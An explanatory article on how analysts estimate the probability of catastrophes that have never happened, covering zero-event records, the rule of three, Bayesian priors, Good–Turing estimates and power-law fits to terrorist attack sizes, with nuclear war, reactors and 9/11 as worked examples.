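# Reasoning About Catastrophic Risks That Have Never Happened

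## What makes unprecedented catastrophes hard to reason about

An unprecedented catastrophe is a disaster of a kind or size that has not occurred in the relevant record. Examples include a nuclear war fought with the full arsenals of two great powers, a physics experiment that destroyed the planet, and a flood higher than any recorded on a river. Governments, engineers, insurers and armies still have to make decisions about these events, such as how high to build a sea wall, whether to switch on a collider, and what to charge for an insurance policy. They cannot estimate the probability from how often the event has happened, so since the middle of the twentieth century they have developed a mix of other methods.

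### Counting events, and what goes wrong at zero

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count the events and divide by the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity they had to occur, such as miles driven, flights flown or years of running a reactor. Road deaths suit this method well. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died over roughly 3.32 trillion vehicle miles, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. If each death were independent of the others, chance would typically shift a yearly total that large by only about 190 (the square root of the count), or half a per cent. Changes in the underlying rate are therefore visible, such as the rise from 1.09 in the second quarter of 2019 to 1.43 in the same quarter of 2020, during the pandemic.

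The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits* (1986), used the same example to show where the method stops working. Statisticians could predict very well how many people would die in cars that year, but nobody could predict the number of serious reactor accidents with nearly as much confidence.

If a catastrophe has never happened, dividing the number of occurrences by the exposure gives a rate of zero, whether the exposure is a week or ten thousand years. A system with a long clean history therefore gets the same estimate as one switched on yesterday. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) describes this problem in forecasting wars, where the standard estimate becomes a certainty when every past observation is the same. The paper compares it to an old puzzle about the sunrise, in which the standard estimate of the chance that the sun rises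 tomorrow is exactly one because it has risen every day on record. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in drug trials and reliability engineering, where the usual method gives any failure not yet seen a probability of zero.

Statisticians have methods for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, but these methods give only an upper bound. Adrian Kent made this point in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) about physicists' assurances that a new collider would not destroy the Earth. Their argument from the absence of past disasters put an upper bound on the risk, but the actual risk could be anywhere from that bound down to zero.

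### Three kinds of missing precedent

Some catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Before the first nuclear explosion in July 1945, some of the people building the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls this the first man-made existential risk. He uses "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Not even a small version of the event had occurred, so people could assess the risk only through physics, which eventually showed that igniting the atmosphere this way was impossible.

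Other catastrophes have happened only at a smaller scale. There have been many terrorist attacks, for example, but very few huge ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Clauset and Woodard estimate the chance of a very large attack by fitting a curve to only the largest attacks on record. For an attack larger than any so far, the estimate is accurate only if the curve still holds beyond the recorded data.

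A few catastrophes happened before anyone kept reliable records. An asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across hit the Yucatán peninsula about 65 million years ago, and scientists link it to the extinction of the dinosaurs. For asteroid impacts, geology and astronomy provide a rough frequency. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a one in 5,000 chance per century. He adds that it would probably take a body between 3 and 10 kilometres across to wipe out humanity, and bodies of that size hit less often.

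Whether a catastrophe counts as unprecedented depends partly on how one describes it. Great powers have fought each other many times, and one of them used nuclear weapons in 1945, but no two states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other.

### Base rates and the choice of reference class

A base rate is how often an event occurs among comparable cases or periods. The reference class is the set of cases we choose as comparable, and that choice can matter more than the counting. For an American driver in 2025, the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles if the class is the whole country, 0.47 if it is Rhode Island and 1.59 if it is New Mexico. We could also class the same driver by age, car, road or time of day, and each of those classes has its own rate.

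Narrowing the class leaves cases that are more like the one at hand, but fewer of them. Rhode Island's figure is based on 37 deaths, so chance alone would typically move it by about 16 per cent. Still, a statistician who starts with tens of thousands of deaths can narrow the class a long way before running out of cases.

An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases, so any estimate based on past frequency must use a broader reference class, and people who disagree about the risk are often disagreeing about which class to use. In 1945, the long history of explosions that had not ignited the atmosphere was irrelevant to whether a nuclear explosion would, because those were chemical explosions and the worry was about temperatures that no chemical explosive reaches. The choice is harder for nuclear war. The record since 1945 contains no nuclear wars, while the record of wars between great powers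 over several centuries gives an alarming rate. Which record is the better guide depends on whether nuclear weapons changed how states behave, and counting past wars can't settle that question.

### Chance, ignorance and what nobody has thought of

A probability can describe randomness in the world, as with dice (aleatory uncertainty), or ignorance about something already settled (epistemic uncertainty). The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a case of epistemic uncertainty. As Bostrom puts it, there was objectively no chance of disaster, but there was a risk given what people knew, and people have to base their decisions on what they know.

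The risk from repeated nuclear tests depends on whether the danger comes from chance or from a mistake in the theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every test carries a one in a thousand chance of disaster through genuine randomness. The chance of at least one disaster over a thousand tests is then about 63 per cent, and a safe first test provides almost no evidence about the risk of later ones. Suppose instead that there is a one in a thousand chance that the physicists have the theory wrong, and that if they do, every test causes a disaster. The chance of disaster over a thousand tests is still one in a thousand, because a safe first test shows that the rest will be safe too.

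Most engineered hazards mix the two. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, an essay on the public opposition to nuclear power, Häfele (1973) pointed out that a prediction needs both the laws of nature and the starting conditions. Newton's law covers every falling apple, but predicting how a particular apple will fall requires measuring its position and velocity. Research can in principle remove ignorance of the laws, but engineers can only reduce their ignorance of the conditions, such as the state of a particular weld. They can therefore make the risk as small as they like, but not zero.

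Weinberg thought the main difficulty was that the probability of a rare accident is itself highly uncertain, whereas physicists know the probabilities of quantum mechanics exactly. He called questions about such probabilities "trans-science". Calculating a very small number doesn't remove the uncertainty because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*, the number holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, and one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. The risk then depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster would be if this calculation were mistaken, unless that probability is also well below one in a million.

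A known unknown is a possibility that someone has listed without knowing how likely or how bad it is. An unknown unknown is one that the people assessing the risk have not thought of. Weinberg noted that reactor analysts may have good figures for valves and pumps but can never be certain they have found every sequence of failures that matters. Leaving out a sequence can only make the estimated risk too low, because a missing sequence adds nothing to the total.

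Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in his list of ways humanity might die out suddenly. He ordered the list roughly by probability and placed this entry above natural disease and asteroid impact. The order is guesswork, and he offered it only as a basis for discussion, but leaving the entry out would have amounted to guessing that its probability was zero. The writer Nassim Taleb calls an unforeseen event a black swan if it has a great impact and people afterwards explain why it was bound to happen.

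### No second try

People made ships, cars and medicines safer largely by fixing what failed after things went wrong. Human institutions for handling danger developed the same way. Bostrom lists the disasters that shaped them, including earthquakes, smallpox, two world wars and Chernobyl. All were terrible, but they left plenty of people alive to learn from them. A society destroyed by a catastrophe cannot learn from it and correct its mistakes.

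Häfele thought that reactor safety had already reached this point. Engineers, like scientists, normally form a hypothesis, test it by experiment and improve it, but he thought no country was large enough to run the experiment. He coined the word "hypotheticality" for this domain, where arguments stay inconclusive because nobody may carry out the test that would settle them. Reactor engineers responded by testing the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. But to draw conclusions about the whole plant from these tests, they already needed an idea of how the parts would interact. Testing larger assemblies helps with that, but the results apply less and less to other plants, until a full-scale test shows only that one machine worked on one occasion.

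Weinberg turned out to be too pessimistic about learning from reactors, if not about accidents. In 1979 a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the country survived, so he could compare the event with a forecast. Norman Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had put the median probability of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of a melt within the first 700 or so reactor-years, when this one happened, was only 3 to 4 per cent. Weinberg thought most of the gap between forecast and outcome could be explained in hindsight by differences between the plant and those Rasmussen had analysed.

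Nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of a civilisation-ending war this decade and another gives 0.01 per cent. If the decade passes without one, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 1.11 to 1, which should change hardly anyone's mind. If the war happens, nobody will be checking forecasts. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain can check that figure against hundreds of similar days. Testing the two war forecasters on other questions helps only if skill at those questions carries over. Survivors also cannot observe a catastrophe that would have killed them, so their history will contain none whether the danger was large or small.

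### Acting on a false alarm and waiting too long

People can make the wrong decision by taking a precaution against something that was never going to happen, or by waiting for proof until the disaster occurs. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If it costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability is one in a thousand. For ordinary risks, people generally know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. For an unprecedented risk, careful people's estimates may range from one in a hundred to one in a million, with the break-even point somewhere in between.

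Häfele gave a reason to think that false alarms can do serious harm. The alternative to nuclear power was burning fossil fuel, which gives off sulphur dioxide. He combined a published death rate with the number of Americans living in polluted areas to estimate 60,000 deaths a year, though he cautioned that the causal link at such low doses was unproven. If the figure was even partly right, abandoning reactors over an accident that was never coming would have killed a great many people. For existential risks, however, Bostrom argues that people can't wait to learn from experience, so they have to act on foresight and accept the harm that precautions may do. The two positions are compatible in principle, but in practice people disagree about whether a given hazard is one that nobody could recover from.

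AI policymakers face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a stronger warning from earlier in the same series that waiting might "make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities and their risks jumped suddenly. Losing the chance to mitigate a risk is much more serious than starting late and having to catch up.

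The lack of a precedent only partly explains this dilemma. Bengio and colleagues trace it partly to gaps in scientific understanding and partly to developers holding information that governments and outside researchers lack. Disclosure could ease the shortage of information before an accident happens. It would help much less with failures that no test anticipates, or with the "unknown unknowns" that Bengio and colleagues say nobody is yet considering.

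### The evidence that remains

Analysts can still estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. A long enough record without one puts an upper limit on its probability, provided that conditions have stayed the same. Analysts can extrapolate from smaller events if the large ones come from the same process. They can also break an accident down into failures they have counts for, such as those of valves, pumps and operators, and combine the rates. This works as long as they have found the important paths to an accident and know which parts tend to fail together. Near misses provide further data, although people often take them as proof that the system is safe.

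Theory can sometimes rule out a hazard, or reveal one, before anybody is hurt. For particle colliders, physicists could also point to cosmic rays, which already produce collisions in nature at far higher energy densities. Bostrom found this more reassuring than theory alone, but noted that something other than energy density might matter. Where theory is weak, people fall back on invented scenarios, expert judgement and warning signs, which all depend heavily on somebody having already imagined roughly the right danger.

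These methods do not all fail for the same reason, which is a good argument for using several. Estimating an upper limit on the probability of a meltdown from a record with no meltdowns does not require a complete list of the ways a reactor can melt down. The list is useful even for a reactor that started up last week and has almost no operating record.

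## What can be inferred from a record with no events

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a record of 81 years as of August 2026. If every year carries the same chance p of at least one nuclear attack, regardless of what happened in earlier years, this record puts an upper limit on p. A single best estimate also requires an assumption about which values of p were plausible before considering the record.

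### The rule of three

If the chance of an attack in any year is p, the chance of a quiet year is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row is about one in 5,000. At 1 per cent, it is 44 per cent. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would give the observed record a chance of less than 5 per cent.

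The limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 81 years, it gives an upper bound of 3.7 per cent a year (3.6 without the approximation).

The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule among doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

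Low bounds require very long records. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a formula by which a bound of 1 per cent requires about 300 event-free trials and a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. An event-free record of 81 years also does little to distinguish one small risk from another. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would produce such a record 92 per cent of the time, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent would produce it 44 per cent of the time, so the record favours the lower risk by only about two to one.

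### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

Bayesian methods turn the record into a single estimate. They start from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the data came in, and reweight each value by how probable it makes the data. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace took every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This prior leads to the rule of succession, under which r events in n independent trials give a chance of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of an event on the next trial (Zabell 1989). With no events, the weight on each p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is 1/(n + 2). After 81 years without an event, the rule gives a chance of 1/83, or 1.2 per cent, for the next year.

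The chance of going several years without an attack is the product of the chances for each year, with the estimated annual risk falling after each year without one. For the next 81 years, the product is 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 162/163, which simplifies to 82/163. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 49.7 per cent chance of at least one nuclear attack in that period.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior in 1946, designed to give consistent answers however the unknown probability is expressed. It is U-shaped, with more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. After n years without an event, the estimated probability of one in the next year is 0.5/(n + 1). Here that is 0.6 per cent, half of Laplace's figure, and the estimate for the next 81 years is about 29 per cent.

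Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two on the same data. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) treat this as a reason not to use a prior. Their alternative may be better founded, but it changes the estimate little, since for records of up to 30 trials it generally gives an answer between the other two.

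### How much of the answer comes from the prior

Neither prior sensibly describes what anyone believed in 1945. Each puts the average chance of a nuclear attack in the first year at one half. Before any data, Laplace's prior also implies a 98.8 per cent chance of an attack within 81 years, and Jeffreys's prior implies a 94 per cent chance. Updating on 81 years without an attack mostly undoes these assumptions.

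An informed prior avoids this but needs information from somewhere. Suppose three forecasters in 1945 all put the yearly risk at 1 per cent, held that view with different degrees of confidence, and then updated on the same record. If the first was about as confident as if they had watched 100 earlier years and seen one attack, their estimate today would be 1/181, or 0.55 per cent. If the second was only as confident as ten years of observation would justify, their estimate would be 0.11 per cent, because the record changes a weakly held view more. If the third was as confident as 1,000 years of observation would justify, their estimate would be 0.93 per cent.

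*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows the same sensitivity in a medical example. A new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them at a rate of 0.15 per cent. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new agent at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95 per cent chance that the new risk is below 0.75 per cent, lowers the upper limit to 0.11 per cent. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes, among other approaches, how reliability engineers borrow data from similar equipment. For nuclear risk, there is no comparable world with a longer history to borrow data from.

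The estimate changes far more if the prior allows that the event may be impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) traces this idea to Haldane and Jeffreys in the early 1930s. Jeffreys gave one third of the prior to "never", one third to "always" and the rest to everything in between. The first year without an event eliminates "always". After 81 such years, "never" has a probability of 98.8 per cent, and the chance of an event next year is 1/83², or about 1 in 6,900. Such a prior makes sense for a question of physical law, such as whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, but makes little sense for the use of nuclear weapons in war, which has already happened.

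### Thirteen ways to put a number on nothing

Engineers often need a figure even when no event has been recorded. In a plant safety study, analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, by the chance that each safeguard fails, so an initial frequency of zero makes the result zero for the whole sequence. Freeman (2011), in *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened*, noted that analysts sometimes hear in review meetings that the frequency is zero because the event has never happened. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, recount the same argument from a 2013 Canadian broadcast, in which one speaker called the safety of a set of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed.

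In 2011, Freeman added a thirteenth statistical method to the twelve he had already collected for estimating the frequency of an event that has not happened. According to a summary in the Stratigery blog post *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, he recommended three of them for records of ten years or more: 1/(3n), 1.3863/(2n) and 1 − 0.5^(1/n), where n is the length of the record in years. The last two give almost the same result, because both find the rate at which there would be a 50% chance of seeing no events in n years.

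Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, considered the usual estimates too pessimistic. They looked for the estimate with the smallest worst-case error in predicting the chance that repeating the same trials would produce no more events than the first run. For a long record of n trials with no events, this estimate is roughly 1/(2.5n), the rate at which such a record would have a two-thirds chance of occurring.

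Applied to the 81 years, the formulas give:

| Method | Formula | Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/n | 3.7% | 5% |
| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% | 37% |
| Even chance | 1 − 0.5^(1/n) | 0.85% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.61% | 61% |
| Quigley and Revie | 1/(2.5n) | 0.49% | 67% |
| Freeman's lowest recommended | 1/(3n) | 0.41% | 72% |

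The figure in each row is close to some constant divided by n. The value of n comes from the record, and the analyst chooses the constant by deciding, explicitly or implicitly, how far luck might explain the absence of events. The highest figure is nine times the lowest, though much of that gap is between an upper bound and the best estimates.

Choosing the highest figure is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues calculated that her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent if the false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three limit, and 5.3 per cent if it was at their best estimate. The supposedly conservative figure therefore understated her risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a different problem in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events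 have been Observed*. When several upper bounds go into one calculation, the pessimism compounds and the result no longer has a 5 per cent error rate.

### Years that are not alike

All these formulas assume identical, independent trials. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example in which the trials differ. By Laplace's rule, a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old has an 81/82 chance. Under the rule, each year survived raises the estimated chance of surviving the next, even though we know that an 80-year-old is more likely to die within a year than a ten-year-old.

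The risk of nuclear war has presumably gone up and down too. If so, the rule of three still limits the total risk over the whole period, but not the risk in any one year. The year of the Cuban missile crisis, 1962, could have carried a 50 per cent chance of nuclear attack and the other 80 years up to 2.8 per cent each, and the chance of a record with no attacks would still be at least 5 per cent. We can use the record to estimate next year's risk only so far as next year resembles the past.

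Independence matters most when the trials are many and alike. Thousands of pipeline joints without a failure are weaker evidence of reliability if one crew welded them all with the same faulty technique. The joints may all fail for the same reason, so the effective number of trials is much smaller than the number of joints.

### Changing the unit or the reference class

The choice of a year as the unit is arbitrary, and it affects Laplace's rule but not the exact version of the upper bound. 81 quiet years and 972 quiet months give the same limit on the risk per year. Under Laplace's rule, however, a forecaster who treats the whole 81 years as one trial gets a one in three chance of an attack in the next 81 years, while one who uses yearly trials gets 49.7 per cent. They have unknowingly started from different priors. Before seeing the record, the first assumed an attack within 81 years was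 as likely as not, and the second assumed it was nearly certain.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove the dependence on the choice of time unit by letting the unit shrink towards zero. After a quiet period of length T, the chance of no event in a further period t becomes T/(T + t), which is one half when the two periods are equal. After 81 quiet years, the chance of an event in the next year is 1/82, almost the same as under Laplace's rule. They warn that the formula amounts to adding one imaginary event to the record, and that it does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For instance, a week after a new reactor starts up, the formula gives an even chance of a meltdown in the second week.

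The estimate also depends on what is counted. The 81 years begin just after the only two nuclear attacks. A record starting a month earlier, when the first bomb was ready, contains one event, or two if Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately. Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives 2.4 or 3.6 per cent for the next year. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, some of the 169 forecasters counted one or two hostile uses, while others set the Second World War aside as an outlier and counted none. For a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, the most common base rate was zero, and some forecasters then used the rule of three. One team said the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters also disagreed about whether to spread the risk evenly over time or to treat the war in Ukraine as an unusually dangerous period.

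One could also count by country. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and together they have had them for roughly 500 state-years since 1945 without an attack. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent per state-year, or a little over 5 per cent a year for all nine. That is higher than the original 3.7 per cent because there are more nuclear states now than for most of the record. But one crisis can involve several states at once, so these trials are not independent either.

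### Kinds of event not yet seen

A record of many different events also contains some information about kinds that nobody has seen yet. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives the example of Maori women under 30 in New Zealand, who had 58 new cases of cancer in 2006. Of the 75 types of cancer in the study, 38 did not appear among these cases, but it would be foolish to conclude that young Maori women do not get them.

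While working to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. The estimate is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. For example, a chemical plant might have logged 20 incidents: nine pump leaks, five valve faults, three power cuts, one lightning strike, one crane collision and one flood. Three types have occurred once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3/20, or a 15 per cent chance that the next incident will be of a type not in the log.

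We can see why this works by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 19. Only the lightning strike, the crane collision and the flood have types that don't. So three of the 20 incidents would have been a new type to someone who had seen all the others.

The method needs no list of possible types, so it is one of the few ways to estimate the probability of unknown unknowns. But the 15 per cent covers all unseen types together and does not indicate whether the new incident will be a broken window or an explosion. The estimate is also unreliable in small samples, as *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes. The typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, and for 20 incidents it could be as large as the estimate. If every type in the log had occurred at least twice,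 the estimate would be zero, even though a new type could still occur.

The computer scientist Alon Orlitsky and his students applied the formula to more than 50,000 terrorist attacks in some 12,000 cities. Their predictions for cities with few or no attacks in the previous year matched the later counts well. Orlitsky described this work at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). He argued there that nothing similar is possible for nuclear war, because it either happens or does not and so provides no large collection of varied events to learn from.

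The estimate also assumes that the next observation comes from the same process as the earlier ones. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how AI systems discover new knowledge, states this condition explicitly. If the chemical plant starts storing hydrogen, it can have hydrogen explosions, but the estimate for the next incident would still be 15 per cent because it is based on a log from before the change.

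## Extrapolating from smaller events: heavy tails, black swans and dragon kings

When a catastrophe is unprecedented only in its size, analysts can use the sizes of smaller events to estimate how often a much larger one should occur. Before 11 September 2001, for example, no terrorist attack had killed thousands of people, but many had killed ten, fifty or a hundred.

### Fitting a tail

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers the largest events. A bell curve's tail thins out extremely fast. A value at least five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and a value at least ten standard deviations above turns up about once in 10²³. Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody is twice as tall as the average person.

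The sizes of earthquakes, fires and wars have much heavier tails. The simplest curve for a heavy tail is the power law. Among events above some threshold m, the share larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

Under this curve, each doubling of size divides the number of events at least that large by 2^α. Estimates for events far larger than any in the data therefore depend heavily on the exponent α. Of the events above the threshold, 1 in 100 is at least 100 times the threshold if α is 1, but only 1 in 1,000 if α is 1.5.

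*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) lists power-law exponents of about 0.4 for the intensity of wars, two thirds for the energy of earthquakes and 3 for daily moves in American share prices. With these exponents, the share of events more than 100 times the threshold would be about 1 in 6 for wars, 1 in 22 for earthquakes and 1 in a million for share prices. An exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite average size. Because the human population is finite, the curve for wars must fall below the power law at some point, but the data may not show where.

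To fit the curve, an analyst picks a threshold m, discards every event below it and calculates α as one divided by the average of ln(x/m) over the remaining events. Choosing the threshold is difficult because setting it too low includes small events that follow a different pattern, while setting it too high leaves too few events to estimate α well.

### How likely was an attack the size of 9/11?

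In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They took out the attack on New York, with its 2,749 recorded deaths, so that it could not influence the fit. The largest attack left was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people. Their procedure tries different thresholds and keeps the one where the curve lies closest to the data. It settled on ten deaths, and the exponent came out at 1.4. (They report it as 2.4, because they write the power law for the density of events at each size, not the share above it.)

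A toll of 2,749 deaths is 275 times the ten-death threshold, so the expected share of attacks above the threshold that are at least that deadly is 275^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The database has 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number on the scale of 9/11 is 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 per cent.

This figure does not account for error in the estimated exponent. To include that error, Clauset and Woodard used a method called the bootstrap. They drew a new list of attacks at random from the old one, so that some attacks appeared several times and others not at all, then refitted the curve and recalculated the probability. After 10,000 rounds the average was 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 20 to 41 per cent. When they let the threshold vary too, the average rose to 35 per cent and the interval widened to 18 to 67 per cent. They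 also tried two curves that eventually fall faster than any power law, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. They could not tell from the data which of the three was right.

Clauset and Woodard concluded that the size of 9/11 was not a statistical fluke, and that the same processes may be behind both the largest attacks and the smaller ones. Their estimate uses data up to 2007, so no one could have calculated it before 9/11. But when they used only attacks before 1998, most of them international, they got a higher estimate of 48 per cent.

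Several statisticians disputed the result in comments that the journal published alongside the paper. Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (1 + ξ(x − m)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail behaves like a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and if it is negative, there is a largest possible event. Mathematicians have shown that this curve approximates the tails of many distributions when the threshold is high enough, which is why hydrologists use it for floods.

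The estimates differ widely:

| Source | Curve | Threshold (deaths) | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | Varies | 35% | 18–67% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
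| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | 100 | About 0 | 0–0.2% |

Reich and Porter preferred the higher thresholds and gave rainfall as an analogy. In the southern United States, ordinary rain comes mostly from thunderstorms and extreme rain mostly from tropical storms, so data on thunderstorms may be a poor guide to extreme rain. They asked whether the 853 attacks with more than ten deaths were comparable to 9/11. But only 33 attacks killed more than 100 people, which is very little data for estimating a curve. The bottom row also implies that 9/11 had practically no chance of happening, unless it came from a process that the other attacks do not reveal.

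In a comment, Mohler (2013) found a related problem with attacks using explosives. Clauset and Woodard's procedure can produce a curve that fits the many mid-sized attacks well but the largest ones badly. When Mohler separately fitted the 43 bombings that killed more than 80 people, the estimated chance of a bombing on the scale of 9/11 fell from 37 per cent to about 4 per cent. Mohler also noted that the overall power law gave a 5 per cent chance that the deadliest attack would kill at least 12,000 people, and doubted whether anyone could do that with knives or guns.

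The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), commenting in the same issue, tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In four of their six set-ups, the 90 per cent intervals contained that probability roughly as often as they should, but in the other two they did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, they put the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 at 19 to 46 per cent, depending on the curve. At 400 attacks a year it was 4 to 12 per cent, and at 10,000 a year it was 64 to 94 per cent. No such attack happened in that decade. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, still ranked 9/11 as the deadliest terrorist attack since 1970, excluding military campaigns and ethnic cleansing.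 The lack of such an attack hardly tests the main forecast, which gave that outcome a probability of 54 to 81 per cent.

### Taleb's black swans

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, thinks such disagreements are unavoidable. In *Prologue to The Black Swan* (2007), he defines a black swan as an outlier that has an extreme impact and that people afterwards explain as if it had been predictable. He calls an event an outlier if "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility".

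Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb says that the worst misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for everyone. The attacks of 11 September were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

Someone who has fitted a power law to past events expects large ones from time to time, without knowing when. A large event that fits a known power law is therefore not necessarily a black swan. Taleb calls such events grey swans.

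Taleb also argues that nobody can calculate the probability of a very rare event from a sample. To know whether a sample is large enough, an analyst must know how heavy the tail is, but the evidence about the tail comes from the same sample. This hardly matters with a bell curve, because no single observation can change the average much. With a heavy tail, the observations that matter most are usually missing. On Clauset and Woodard's curve, attacks at least as large as 9/11 make up 1 in 2,600 of those above the threshold but account for about 11 per cent of the expected deaths. Most records of 994 attacks would contain no attack that large, so averaging one would probably underestimate the long-run death toll.

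Errors also grow with distance from the data. Clauset and Woodard give the exponent a margin of error of 0.1. A shift of that size changes the expected number of 9/11-sized attacks by a factor of about 1.8, and of attacks with 100,000 deaths by a factor of 2.5. Both figures assume that the power law is the right curve, which Taleb thinks nobody can check.

This is a good argument against trusting a single number, but a weaker one against using the data at all. An estimate of between 1 and 35 per cent would still have been useful to an insurer who had assumed one in a million. Taleb himself advises worrying less about improving predictions and more about being able to withstand their errors.

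### Were 2008 and COVID-19 black swans?

The financial crisis of 2008 clearly had an extreme impact, and many people explained it afterwards. It is less clear whether anything in the past pointed to its possibility. Banking crises and property crashes had happened many times, and some investors had bet heavily on American mortgage defaults. But Clauset and Woodard note that standard financial models wrongly assumed thin tails, and so gave widespread defaults on subprime loans a negligible probability. The crisis was a black swan for people who relied on those models, but not for the investors who had bet on defaults.

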